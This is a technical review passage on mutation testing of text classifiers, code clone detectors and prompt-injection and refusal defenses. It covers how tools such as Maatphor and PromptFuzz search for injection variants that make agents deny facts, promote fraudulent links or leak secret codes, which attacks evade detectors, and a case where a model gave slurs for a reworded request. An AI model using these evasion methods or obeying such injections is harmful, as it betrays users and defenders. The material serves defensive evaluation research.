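Each mutant had to pass two automatic checks. The first used a separate model to estimate whether the seed implied the mutant and whether the mutant implied the seed, and took the lower estimate. Checking both directions matters because a mutant that drops half of a sentence may still follow from the seed. The second rejected mutants that read much less naturally than the seed.

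In some settings, these checks removed most of the apparent failures. When the tester deleted influential words from film reviews, 17.57% of the mutants changed the DistilBERT classifier's prediction. After the checks, the rate was 1.71%, so a tester who skipped them would have greatly exaggerated how fragile the classifier was.

The checks were permissive, however, accepting any mutant with an implication score above 0.08, where 1 would mean certainty. One mutant in the paper changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and scores 0.65, even though it arguably turns praise into criticism. People judged a sample of mutants, and 94.7% of those that passed the implication check kept their original label.

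The study reports 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods, but most of that gain came from using a language model to rewrite the text. Weakening the most influential word produced a verified failure 4.63% of the time, compared with 3.91% for weakening a random word and 1.48% for deleting words. When the language model added distracting words, choosing their location by importance made no reliable difference. Rewriting took about 4.7 seconds per mutant, while rule-based changes took 0.2 seconds.

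The failures also helped show which words the classifiers relied on. Some classifiers labelled software reports largely by words such as "bug" or "question". News classifiers relied on the names of news agencies, so removing "AFP" from a story about European stocks could change its predicted topic. The news classifiers had still scored at least 91% on the original benchmark.

### Programs that look different but do the same thing

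A code clone detector decides whether two pieces of code perform the same function. Developers use these detectors to find duplicated code and to apply a bug fix everywhere it is needed. The task resembles injection detection because both require a classifier to recognise the same behaviour in different forms.

In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on three benchmarks. They wrote 51 mutation operators that change code while preserving its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, adding zero to a number or replacing one kind of loop with another. They applied these operators to the second program in each pair and left the first program, the correct label and the detector unchanged.

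They measured performance with F1, which combines missed clones and false alarms. With TP for correctly detected clones, FP for false alarms and FN for missed clones:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Ten of the detectors were classifiers trained for the task, and the other four were general models that received instructions in a prompt. The trained detectors scored above 90% on a benchmark in 25 cases. In 21 of those cases, the score fell by at least 10 percentage points after rewriting with all 51 operators. Some of the falls were much larger:

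| Detector | Benchmark | F1 on original code | F1 on rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | OJClone | 99.7% | 52.9% |
| xASTNN | OJClone | 99.3% | 90.4% |
| CodeBERT | Google Code Jam | 94.1% | 19.9% |
| ASTNN | Google Code Jam | 93.0% | 28.8% |
| Jev (prompted) | Google Code Jam | 99.8% | 91.4% |

These results suggest that mutation can add information to a benchmark, because rewriting the code reversed some of the detectors' rankings. On OJClone, CodeBERT led xASTNN by less than half a point on the original code, but xASTNN led by 37 points after rewriting. A developer could not have predicted this reversal from the two original scores. If every detector had instead lost 20 points, the mutants would have shown that the original scores were too optimistic, but the developer would still have chosen the same detector.

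Mutation can also reveal changes that don't show up in an average score. GPT-OSS, a general model, scored almost the same on BigCloneBench, a benchmark of Java code, before and after the code was rewritten. But 3.5% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong, and 4% changed from wrong to right.

The extra information depends on which mutations the tester chooses. Reordering code changed F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 tests of trained detectors, so a tester who used only reordering operators would have judged the detectors robust. Even similar operators can expose different errors. Each of two replacements for a common type of loop reduced CodeBERT's F1 on Google Code Jam by about one point, but of the pairs newly misclassified after at least one replacement, only 38% were newly misclassified after both.

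This also matters for MTTM's retraining result, because a classifier that has learned to handle one form of a change may still fail on another. Xu and colleagues suggest withholding some forms during training and then testing the classifier on them, but they did not run that experiment.

After the code in BigCloneBench was rewritten, ASTNN continued to find nearly all the real clones, but it also labeled 98.6% of the non-clone pairs as clones. Its F1 was still 88.6% because most of the pairs in that test were real clones. A test of an injection detector that mutated only attacks would miss such false alarms.

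Xu and colleagues also checked whether a different threshold would restore performance. On Google Code Jam, seven of the eight trained detectors with available scores could no longer separate clones from other pairs much better than chance, and some did worse, so no threshold could help them. On OJClone, ASTNN still scored most clones higher than other pairs, but the best threshold raised its F1 only from 73.8% to 76.9%.

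Applying all 51 operators at once is a severe test, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their operators do not represent how often such differences occur in real code. On Google Code Jam, a lighter set of 11 operators reduced GPT-OSS's performance by an average of about 2 points, compared with 27 for the full set. Some rewritten programs also became too long for the detectors to process in full. On the same benchmark, in a comparison that included lighter rewrites, CodeBERT's classification changed for 15.8% of the clones that had grown past its estimated limit and for 8.8% of similar clones that had not. Length therefore contributed to the losses but does not explain all of them.

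### Checking equivalence in code and in prose

A tester can check rewritten code by running it. Before each change, Xu and colleagues' software checked whether the surrounding code allowed it. For example, a loop may contain a statement that skips to the next iteration. Handling that statement differently in the new loop could change the program's behavior, so the software had to account for the statement or leave the loop unchanged.

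They then compiled the complete programs and ran the original and rewritten versions on the same inputs. Each of the 557 rewritten Google Code Jam programs compiled if its original did. They could compare 383 of them, on a total of 1,821 inputs, and found no difference in behaviour. They also found none in a similar check of 782 OJClone programs on 3,461 inputs.

These tests make it unlikely that faulty mutants caused the large losses, but they do not prove equivalence, because two programs can agree on every tested input and differ on another. BigCloneBench provides weaker evidence because it contains fragments that cannot run alone, so Xu and colleagues could check only that the rewritten code followed the rules of the language. However, the trained detectors' losses were generally larger on Google Code Jam, where the researchers could run the programs.

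Prose can't be checked by compiling and running it, as code can. Terragni points out that these checks give a clear pass or fail, so a tester can compare code outputs with fewer false alarms. The rules for changing prose are also less exact. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* contrasts changing x to −x when squaring a number, which leaves no room for interpretation, with an instruction to replace keywords with unrelated terms. Two testers could choose different keywords.

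Trying a mutated injection on a target model is the closest thing to running a program. However, a mutant that fails on that model may still contain the injected request, as in Biswas's rewriting experiment.

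## Published mutation tests of injection defenses and their scores

The first tools for mutating prompt injections tried each mutant on a target model and used the result to write a better one. Some newer tests instead apply the same fixed changes to every attack and count how many mutants a detector misses. The two kinds of test produce similar-looking scores that measure different things.

### Tools that search for working variants

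Salem and colleagues at Microsoft built Maatphor in 2023 for defenders who had just learned of a new injection. Defenders at the time usually responded by adding an instruction or a filter aimed at that particular attack. The researchers argued that defenders should also test such a fix against variants of the attack.

Maatphor starts with one known injection and its goal. A language model writes a variant that has the same goal but a different style. Maatphor places the variant in a web page, has an agent summarise the page or answer a question about it, and checks whether the output achieves the attacker's goal. It normally runs each variant five times and records the share of runs that succeed. The language model then uses the best variants and their scores to write the next variant.

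Salem and colleagues tried three goals: denying a fact stated on the page, promoting a fraudulent link and changing the agent's style of speech. None of the seeds worked in five attempts. Within 40 rounds, Maatphor found a variant for each goal that scored at least 60%, and several variants promoting the link scored 100%. It found fewer effective variants when the researchers turned off the feedback.

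The best score out of many is likely to be partly luck. Suppose each of 50 variants has a true success rate of 20%. The chance that at least one succeeds in three or more of its five runs is about 95%, so a top score of 60% could easily come from a much weaker attack. To rule this out, a tester would have to run the winning variant again. Luck is a less likely explanation for the perfect scores, which would occur in fewer than 2% of searches under the same assumptions.

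A failed search is also weak evidence that a defense works. When Maatphor worked out the goal of the fraudulent link by itself, no variant scored above 20%. A goal the researchers wrote also failed, but a slightly reworded version led to the perfect scores against the same target.

*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao et al., 2024) adapted the search methods of software fuzzing. It targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, protected by defensive instructions that players of an online game had written. The attacker had to make the model reveal a secret code or print a phrase granting access. A language model mutated the attacks using five operators, such as shortening an attack, rephrasing it or combining it with another.

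PromptFuzz first applies every operator to 80 attacks written by people and tries the mutants on a set of practice defenses. It then spends most of its budget on the seeds and operators that worked best. Mutants that succeed can become seeds themselves, so later mutants may be several steps away from anything a person wrote. Yu and colleagues measured the share of 150 new defenses that the attacks overcame:

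| Attacks counted | Secret code, seeds | Secret code, mutants | Access phrase, seeds | Access phrase, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 20.7% | 64.9% | 18.0% | 75.3% |
| Five best attacks together | 44.0% | 84.0% | 38.7% | 86.0% |
| All attacks together | 74.7% | 92.9% | 80.0% | 98.5% |

The last row favours the mutants because there were only 80 seeds, while the budget of 150,000 queries was enough to try 1,000 mutants on all 150 defenses. The first row is a fairer comparison, but the search chose its best mutant using the same 150 defenses, and that mutant might do worse on others. Some mutants did work in the live game, where Yu and colleagues entered ten of them and reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts within two hours.

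These scores are for a model with protective instructions, and the search did not use a detector. Yu and colleagues separately submitted the 20 most successful attacks of each kind to two commercial detectors. The detectors missed at most 5% of the mutants that had worked best on ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to resist injections and repeated the search, one detector missed 70% to 90% of the best mutants and the other missed 40% to 45%.

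Yu and colleagues suggest that the more resistant model forced the search to find less conspicuous attacks. The percentages are rough because each group had only 20 attacks, but the difference is large. Mutation does not always make attacks harder to detect. One detector missed 5 of the 20 best human-written attacks for printing the access phrase, but none of the 20 best mutants from the search on the ordinary model. Yu and colleagues did not compare each of these mutants with its own seed, so the results cannot show how often mutation turned a detected attack into a missed one.

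### Fixed changes to harmful and benign requests

A search produces different attacks for each target, which makes two defenses hard to compare. With fixed changes, every detector receives the same mutants.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) trains a small detector of injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests on Russian and English, and tests it by applying fixed changes to seed requests. The seeds were 345 harmful and 450 benign requests in Russian on matching topics, such as drugs and pharmacology. The test therefore mostly measures how the detector handles altered requests for harmful content, which may differ from how it handles altered injections.

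They applied eight changes to almost every seed. Five of the eight also appeared in the detector's training data.

| Change | Used in training | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Written in the Latin alphabet | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Symbols inserted | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
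| Characters replaced | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Typed with the wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| All eight changes | – | 12.3% | 13.9% |

Informal rewriting caused by far the most misses. This could be because it is the only one of the eight changes that alters the wording, or because it was not in the training data. Lack of training alone does not predict failure, since the detector handled lower-case text well without having trained on it. Rewriting is also the change most likely to remove the harmful request, and where it did, the detector was right not to flag the text.

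The effect of training is clearer in an earlier version of the detector. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the examples of wrong-layout typing from its training data, its miss rate on such text rose from 35.7% to 62.6%. Training on the other changes did not prepare the detector for the one it had not seen. MTTM's retraining experiment included no such test.

Even a small difference between the training and test versions of a change may matter. In one build, the two versions of the wrong-layout change treated six Cyrillic letters differently, and the detector missed 67.5% of the harmful requests. After Oblakov and colleagues matched the versions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. They caution that the builds also differed in other ways, so the six letters may not explain the whole improvement.

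The choice of baseline also affects how harmful a mutation appears. The detector flagged 1.6% of all 4,234 unaltered benign requests, but 5.3% of the 450 that Oblakov and colleagues later mutated. The rate after mutation was 13.9%, which is almost nine times the rate for the full set but less than three times the rate for the same 450 requests before mutation. The second comparison isolates the effect of the mutation.

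Paraphrasing would be a more relevant test for most injections than odd spelling. *Gate AI*, a preprint from the vendor of the detector it evaluates, lists a paraphrase-invariance probe meant to show how much the detector depends on particular words. The preprint gives no procedure or result for the probe.

### The same injection in different page views

Web pages allow a metamorphic test that leaves the injection unchanged. An agent may read a page as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), as an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers) or as a screenshot. If a page contains an injection, a detector should flag it in all four views.

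Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built a benchmark of 38,675 page pairs that makes this test possible. The two pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection. Of the injections, 32,187 came from real websites. The researchers kept the text of the injections and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. They had a language model check that each injection was present in every view, and discarded pairs that repeatedly failed this check.

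The paper reports that recall, the share of attacks that a detector flags, fell by 13.69 to 15.91 percentage points in Markdown for three of the benchmark's 24 types of attack, including attempts to give the model a new role. Recall fell by 4.17 points for attacks that explicitly tell the model to ignore its instructions. Chen and colleagues do not say which detector they tested, so these figures cannot represent detectors in general.

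The overall results vary widely between detectors. Since the test has one clean page for every attacked page, recall follows from the published accuracy and false-positive rate:

recall = 2 × accuracy − (1 − false-positive rate)

The table uses this formula to calculate the share of attacks missed. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on other pages from the benchmark. The rest are general language models given a detection prompt.

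| Detector | Attacks missed, HTML | Attacks missed, Markdown | Benign pages flagged, HTML | Benign pages flagged, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% | 3.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2.1% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.4% | 38.0% | 30.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.3% | 39.5% | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.2% | 27.8% | 48.4% | 28.8% |

GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in both views. In Markdown, BrowseSafe-Guard missed more attacks and raised more false alarms, so it became worse at telling attacked pages from clean ones. GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 nano flagged fewer pages of both kinds, so they missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms. GPT-OSS's overall accuracy even rose slightly, from 71.6% to 73.6%, although a test on only the attacked pages would have shown a large loss of robustness.

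Truncation alone may explain some of the extra misses. Chen and colleagues limited Markdown inputs to 40,000 characters, so a detector may never have received an injection near the end of a very long page.

Screenshots made a larger difference for some models. GPT-5.4 nano missed about 75% of the attacks in screenshots, compared with 5.2% in HTML. It also flagged only 6.7% of the benign screenshots, so here too it flagged far fewer attacks and benign inputs than in HTML.

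The benchmark includes dozens of languages, but Chen and colleagues did not translate the injections, so comparing recall between languages would mean comparing different attacks. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because an English injection appears on a page in another language.

The injections are probably also easier to recognise than those on the web as a whole. Chen and colleagues asked three language models twice each whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. The benchmark therefore leaves out injections that these models tended to miss. One of the three, GPT-5.5, was also among the detectors tested.

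A model's detection score is a poor predictor of whether it would resist an injection while carrying out a task. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model had flagged the page in the separate detection test.

### Three scores from one set of results

Researchers can summarise the same mutation test in at least three ways. In an invented example, a detector flags 95 of 100 attacks, and a tester makes five mutants of each attack. The detector misses 57 of the 475 mutants made from attacks it flagged, and 20 of the 25 made from attacks it missed.

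| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misses over all mutants | 77 of 500 | 15.4% |
| Violations where the seed was flagged | 57 of 475 | 12% |
| Flagged seeds with at least one missed mutant | 12 to 57 of 95 | 13% to 60% |

The last result is a range because the total number of misses does not show how they are distributed across seeds. The detector misses 57 mutants, or 12%. These could come from as few as 12 seeds, if it misses all five mutants of 11 seeds and two of another, or from as many as 57, if it misses one mutant per seed.

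The share of all mutants that a detector misses is an ordinary false-negative rate on a new set of attacks. It includes attacks that the detector missed even before mutation, so a tester has to compare it with the rate on the seeds. MTTM's error-finding rate counts violations only where the detector flagged the seed. This isolates the attacks that the detector stopped catching after mutation, but it ignores the seeds the detector missed.

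The share of seeds with a missed mutant matters most when an attacker can try several wordings, but it depends heavily on how many mutants the tester makes. If every mutant had an independent 12% chance of getting through, five mutants per seed would leave 47% of seeds with at least one missed mutant, and 20 would leave 92%. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of mutants per seed. In the PromptFuzz results, the share of defenses that failed similarly rose as Yu and colleagues counted more attacks.

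Readers can sometimes estimate the scores a paper leaves out from the counts it publishes. Oblakov and colleagues report that their detector missed 339 of 2,756 mutated harmful requests, or 12.3%. It had missed about 14 of the 345 seeds. The violation rate for the seeds it flagged was between about 9% and 13%, depending on how many of the 339 missed mutants came from the missed seeds. At least 31% of all seeds had at least one missed mutant, because informal rewriting alone produced misses for that many.

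For GPT-OSS on BrowseSafe++, the published figures allow a more exact estimate. It missed an average of 30% of attacks across the three text views. It caught 87.7% of attacks in at least one view, and 18.5% of those in only one. These figures and the recall in each view imply that it caught about half of the attacks in all three views and missed the other half in at least one. A developer who screens every page in all three views and blocks it after any flag would miss 12% of attacks. An attacker who knew which view GPT-OSS would fail on for each attack could get about 50% of attacks past it.

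### Why mutants of one seed are not independent

Five mutants of one seed provide less information than five separate attacks because the mutants share the seed's request and often its length, topic and structure. If a detector misses one mutant because it does not recognise that kind of request, it will probably miss the others too.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the results for mutants of the same seed are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With n seeds and m mutants of each, the results are about as informative as this many independent attacks:

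effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In the invented example, 95 flagged seeds have 475 mutants, and the detector misses 12% of them. The uncertainty depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of attacks | Approximate 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 9% to 15% |
| 0.5 | 158 | 7% to 17% |
| 1 | 95 | 5% to 19% |

If ρ is 1, a tester learns no more from five mutants of each seed than from one. A tester who treats the 475 mutants as independent would still report the narrowest interval. To avoid this, the tester can repeatedly draw seeds at random, keeping all of each seed's mutants together, and measure how much the miss rate varies.

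As a check, *Gate AI* keeps near-copies of prompts together when splitting data for training and testing, although the preprint reports that its method misses heavy paraphrases and translations. But it calculates confidence intervals by drawing individual prompts at random, which would make the intervals too narrow if many of those prompts were mutants of the same few seeds.

The same caution applies to the 2,756 mutants in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test, which came from only 345 seeds. Applying a ninth change to each seed would add about 345 mutants but no new requests.

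### Why benign texts must be mutated too

A detector, like MTTM's retrained classifier, may catch mutated attacks only because it flags odd-looking text. Testing it on mutated benign texts can reveal this.

In the HiveTraceGuard-Pro test, the detector missed only slightly more harmful requests when they were written in capitals (7.0%, up from 4.1%), but it flagged many more benign ones (17.3%, up from 5.3%). Many people write in capitals or forget to switch their keyboard layout, so false alarms of this kind would affect legitimate users.

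Training on mutants does not necessarily solve this. Oblakov and colleagues included altered benign requests in the training data, but changes that helped the detector catch more altered attacks still often made it flag more altered benign requests, and vice versa. Six rounds of additional data and one change of training objective did not remove the trade-off. These experiments all used the same small model, so a larger one might do better.

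A change in the proportion of benign texts can raise a detector's F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, even when the detector makes both errors more often. Oblakov and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a larger detector. After mutation, its false-negative rate rose from 8% to 15% and its false-positive rate from 3% to 5%, but its F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.89. The unaltered set had about twelve benign requests for every harmful one, while the mutated set had fewer than two, so false alarms lowered F1 much less.

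Benign texts also need checking, because a mutation can make a harmless text resemble an instruction. Chen and colleagues kept a clean page only if Claude Sonnet 5 classified it as benign in every view. When they later tested the same model as a detector, with a different prompt, it flagged 21% to 28% of the clean pages. Either the detection prompt made the model flag too many pages, or the earlier check passed pages it should have rejected. Someone would have to read the disputed pages to tell which.

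For agents, the equivalent of a benign text is the same task without the injection. An agent that stops using its tools will resist every injection that requires one, however the attacker words it, so the tester has to confirm that the agent still completes the injection-free task.

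## Deciding whether a mutated test has exposed a failure

A tester can easily read a detector's verdict, but has more difficulty establishing whether the mutant is still an attack and, when running a whole model or agent, whether the defense failed.

In the running example, an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. If a detector lets through a rewritten version of the attack, a tester still has to decide whether the new text asks for the notes. The tester also has to decide whether it counts as a failure when the assistant drafts an email containing the notes but doesn't send it. Both decisions are instances of the oracle problem, so labelling the seeds doesn't fully solve it.

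### How 312 apparent failures became 19

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these decisions matter. Its tool, LEST, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they detect injections, but the relation has the same form. A model that refuses a seed should also refuse a mutant that makes the same request.

LEST starts from system cards, documents in which developers describe how their models behave. The researchers found 56 safety claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged that prompts could test 29 of them. For 11 of the 29, refusal was the right behaviour to check.

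The seeds were 97 requests about discrimination, violence and self-harm from SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful prompts. Seven mutation operators changed them, for example by replacing words with near-synonyms, inserting or deleting an adjective, paraphrasing the request, or substituting one social group for another. Automated filters rejected mutants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, too far from the seed in meaning, or almost identical to it. A further selection for variety left 1,836 mutants.

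Claude refused 94 of the 97 seeds and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Three classifiers then labelled each response to a mutant as refusal or compliance by majority vote. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the seed but appeared to comply with the mutant.

Three researchers reviewed each of these cases. They first judged whether the mutant kept the harmful intent of its seed. If the answer was yes or unclear, they also judged whether the response really complied.

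| Question | Cases | Yes | No | Unclear | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mutant keep the harmful intent? | 312 | 88 | 159 | 47 | 18 |
| Does the response really comply? | 135 | 19 | 94 | 13 | 9 |

Only 19 cases (6.1%) received a yes to both questions. Even if every unclear or disputed case were a real failure, the total would be at most 59 (19%). Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap between these counts and the classifiers' labels either. When Moshood and colleagues ran the 312 mutants four more times, the classifiers still labelled about 80% of the responses as compliance.

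Some of the human judgments were close calls. In the paper's main example, the seed asks for slurs to use against one ethnic group, and the mutant asks which slurs will be used against another. Claude refused the first request but answered the second with a list, which it described as potentially useful for content moderation. A reader could take the mutant as a question about abuse rather than a request for help with it. Agreement among the three researchers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.557, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

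The true number of failures could also be higher than 19. The researchers reviewed only the cases the classifiers flagged, so they would have missed any harmful answer the classifiers mistook for a refusal.

### What the gap means for unvalidated scores

Across both models, LEST ran 3,417 tests in which the model had refused the seed. The apparent violation rate was 9.1%, and the confirmed rate was 0.6%. The size of the gap depended on the topic:

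| Topic of the seed | Tests | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 1,225 | 209 (17.1%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Violence and related harm | 1,244 | 43 (3.5%) | 13 (1.0%) |
| Self-harm and mental health | 948 | 60 (6.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |

People confirmed about one in 42 of the apparent failures on discrimination, compared with almost one in three on violence. The apparent failures alone had made the models look much weaker on discrimination. The 19 confirmed failures came from only 11 combinations of model and seed, which is too few to rank the topics. But the difference in confirmation rates shows that a tester can't correct an unvalidated score by multiplying it by 6.1%.

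In a separate sample of 150 LEST mutants, 89.3% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28.2% of those behind the apparent failures. The lower rate reflects a selection effect, not unusually poor mutants. A model is right to answer a mutant that has become harmless, so harmless mutants are overrepresented among the apparent failures.

If the sample was representative, about 364 of the 3,417 tests used a mutant whose intent was lost or unclear. The classifiers flagged 224 of these (about 61%), but only 88 of the other 3,053 (about 3%).

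Faulty mutants distort the results more as defenses improve. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attack mutants have accidentally become harmless, and that a detector correctly passes all 100. The table shows what a tester who doesn't check the mutants would report:

| Real attacks missed (of 900) | Apparent misses (of 1,000) | Share of apparent misses that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 270 (30%) | 370 (37.0%) | 27% |
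| 18 (2%) | 118 (11.8%) | 85% |
| 9 (1%) | 109 (10.9%) | 92% |

The last detector misses half as many real attacks as the one above it, but their unvalidated scores are almost the same.

Checking a random sample of all mutants doesn't solve this problem. Annotators for Wang and colleagues gave a sample of MTTM mutants high toxicity ratings, but the sample wasn't drawn specifically from the mutants that the moderation software missed, which determine the error-finding rate. The apparent errors could therefore include a higher share of harmless messages than the sample did, although this risk is smaller for MTTM than for LEST because many of MTTM's operators change only how words look or are spelled.

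### The 44% finding

Huang, He and colleagues (2022) found in *AEON* that 44% of the test cases from leading generators were false alarms, a figure the MTTM paper later cites. They used four generators, most of which replaced individual words, to test classifiers on five datasets. The classifiers judged sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing.

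The generators produced 8,000 test cases, and the classifiers gave an unexpected answer on 3,262 of them. Huang and colleagues drew 100 of these apparent errors from each dataset and had three people judge each one. In 44% of the 500 cases, the label people chose differed from the one carried over from the seed. For example, one generator changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" in a film review but kept the label "negative".

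The 44% is therefore a share of the apparent errors, although both papers apply it to generated test cases in general. *AEON* also reports that 1,435 test cases exposed real errors. But 1,435 is 44% of 3,262, so it appears to be the estimated number of false alarms, which would leave about 1,827 real errors.

Huang and colleagues also built a filter that compares a seed and its mutant across the whole text and again within a few words of each change, because a single altered word has little effect on a whole-text score. The filter also estimates how natural the mutant sounds. Selecting test cases with it reduced the share of apparent errors that were false alarms from 44.0% to 26.2%.

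These results come from 2022 generators and classifiers, so they don't estimate how often current language models spoil an attack when they rewrite it. But the problem persisted with newer models. Faulty changes to the input were also the most common cause of false alarms in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*.

### What each oracle gets wrong

Even when a mutant is clearly an attack, the tester needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the attack succeeded. Terragni observes that a program that compares outputs effectively becomes part of the oracle, so its errors affect the results. Published tests use four main kinds of oracle.

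**Fixed marker strings.** Each injected instruction in the SEP benchmark has a distinctive answer that serves as a marker. If the injection asks which river runs through London, the marker is "Thames". Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, found that searching for the marker alone was unreliable. The search counts a resisted injection as a successful attack if the marker occurs inside another word or if the model quotes the injected request without following it.

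A search can also miss successful injections. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, criticise earlier tests for checking only the start of the response, since a model may carry out the injected task later. When they re-evaluated the SecAlign defense on one dataset, 38.0% of plain injections succeeded. Mutation can cause another kind of miss. If a translated mutant makes the model answer in Portuguese, the model will call the river "Tâmisa", and a search for "Thames" will find nothing.

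Tests of agents can check what the agent does instead of what it says. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), each check is a yes-or-no condition on the agent's tool calls, their arguments and the emails it sent. The benchmark scores the attack separately from the user's task, because an agent can complete both. *COPEX* (2026) has a language model apply the rules but instructs it to treat the record of tool calls as decisive. If an agent makes the forbidden call and then reports an injection, the attack still counts as successful.

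These checks are more likely to miss a failure than to report a false one. *Beyond Instruction Override* counts a crashed check as finding no failure. A check for a particular account number would also miss a successful theft if the mutation had changed the number. Attacks can also partly succeed, so *LivePI* (2026) records separately whether the injection influenced the agent and whether the attacker achieved the goal.

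A language model can judge free text, but its accuracy varies greatly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests. One automated judge had marked all of these responses as harmful, but people marked only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so using several judges does not guarantee a correct verdict.

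Peng and colleagues had much better results with a narrower question. It is easier to decide whether a response names a river, for example, than whether it is harmful. They first searched for the marker, then asked two models three times each whether the response addressed the injected request. They counted an attack as successful only if all six answers were yes. Human reviewers agreed with all 300 results they checked, including 33 successes, but they checked only fixed attacks. The strict rule could also miss a success if one answer was wrong.

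A judge's verdict can also depend on which version of the request it receives. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) describes a test in which the HarmBench judge assessed the same saved responses with either the original harmful request or the disguised version. The results differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. A mutation tester must likewise choose whether to show the judge the seed or the mutant.

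Small judging errors add up when each seed has many mutants. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of the attacks that a defense resists as successful, and its errors are independent. With 20 mutants per seed, about a third of the seeds would show at least one failure even if the defense resisted every attack.

Human reviewers can consider context and unexpected wording, but they need a clear definition of failure. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Reviewers who required working instructions would have counted fewer failures. Cost also limits how much people can check, although Huang and colleagues paid only about £300 for three judgments on each of 500 cases.

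| Oracle | May report a failure that did not happen | May miss a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Marker string | The model quotes the injection, or the marker is part of another word | The answer uses other words or appears where the search does not look |
| Tool-call check | The user's own task requires the same call | The harm is in the text, or the mutation changed the expected argument |
| Language model as judge | The response only sounds compliant | The judge misreads the response or receives the wrong version of the request |
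| Human review | Reviewers use too broad a definition | Reviewers never see the case |

### When the injection is not carried out

Tests usually count a defense as successful if the model does not carry out the injection. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide a different failure. If a user asks for a translation of some product reviews, and one review contains an instruction, the model should translate the instruction like the rest of the text. A model that leaves it out passes the test, but its translation is incomplete.

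The SecFid benchmark is designed so that a model's output differs depending on whether it carries out an injection, treats it as part of the document, or ignores it. In one example, the user asks for a list of all universities mentioned in a document, and the injected text asks which state Stanford University is in. If the model carries out the injection, it answers "California". If it treats the injection as part of the document, it adds Stanford to the list. If it ignores the injection, Stanford is missing. With an injection that only told the model to print a certain word, the last two outcomes would look the same, because the correct list would be the same in both.

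SecFid contains 1,168 such cases across four tasks: translating, editing, extracting names and counting them. Hermon and colleagues define two scores:

security = 1 − share of injections executed

fidelity = 1 − share of injections ignored

They tested 48 configurations of models, defenses and reasoning settings, and none scored high on both. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, alone and with four defenses that change the model or its input:

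| Defense | Executed | Processed as data | Ignored | Neither processed nor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 50.2% | 7.7% | 42.1% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 67.0% | 26.1% | 6.9% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% | 8.6% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 53.6% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 39.6% | 24.7% | 35.7% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. The rows add up to more than 100% because a model can execute an injection and also process it as data.

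SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure, but the model ignored injected text more often with DefensiveTokens. Of the injections that the undefended model had executed, the model processed 54.0% as data and ignored 36.6% with SecAlign. With DefensiveTokens, it processed 26.8% as data and ignored 60.3%.

The fidelity score counts every response as faithful unless it ignores the text, so refusals and incoherent answers count too. ASIDE therefore scores 75.3% and DefensiveTokens 46.3%, although the model processed the text correctly about equally often with both. For translation and editing, SecFid also uses embedding similarity to classify responses as "processed" or "ignored", and this can miss small but important differences.

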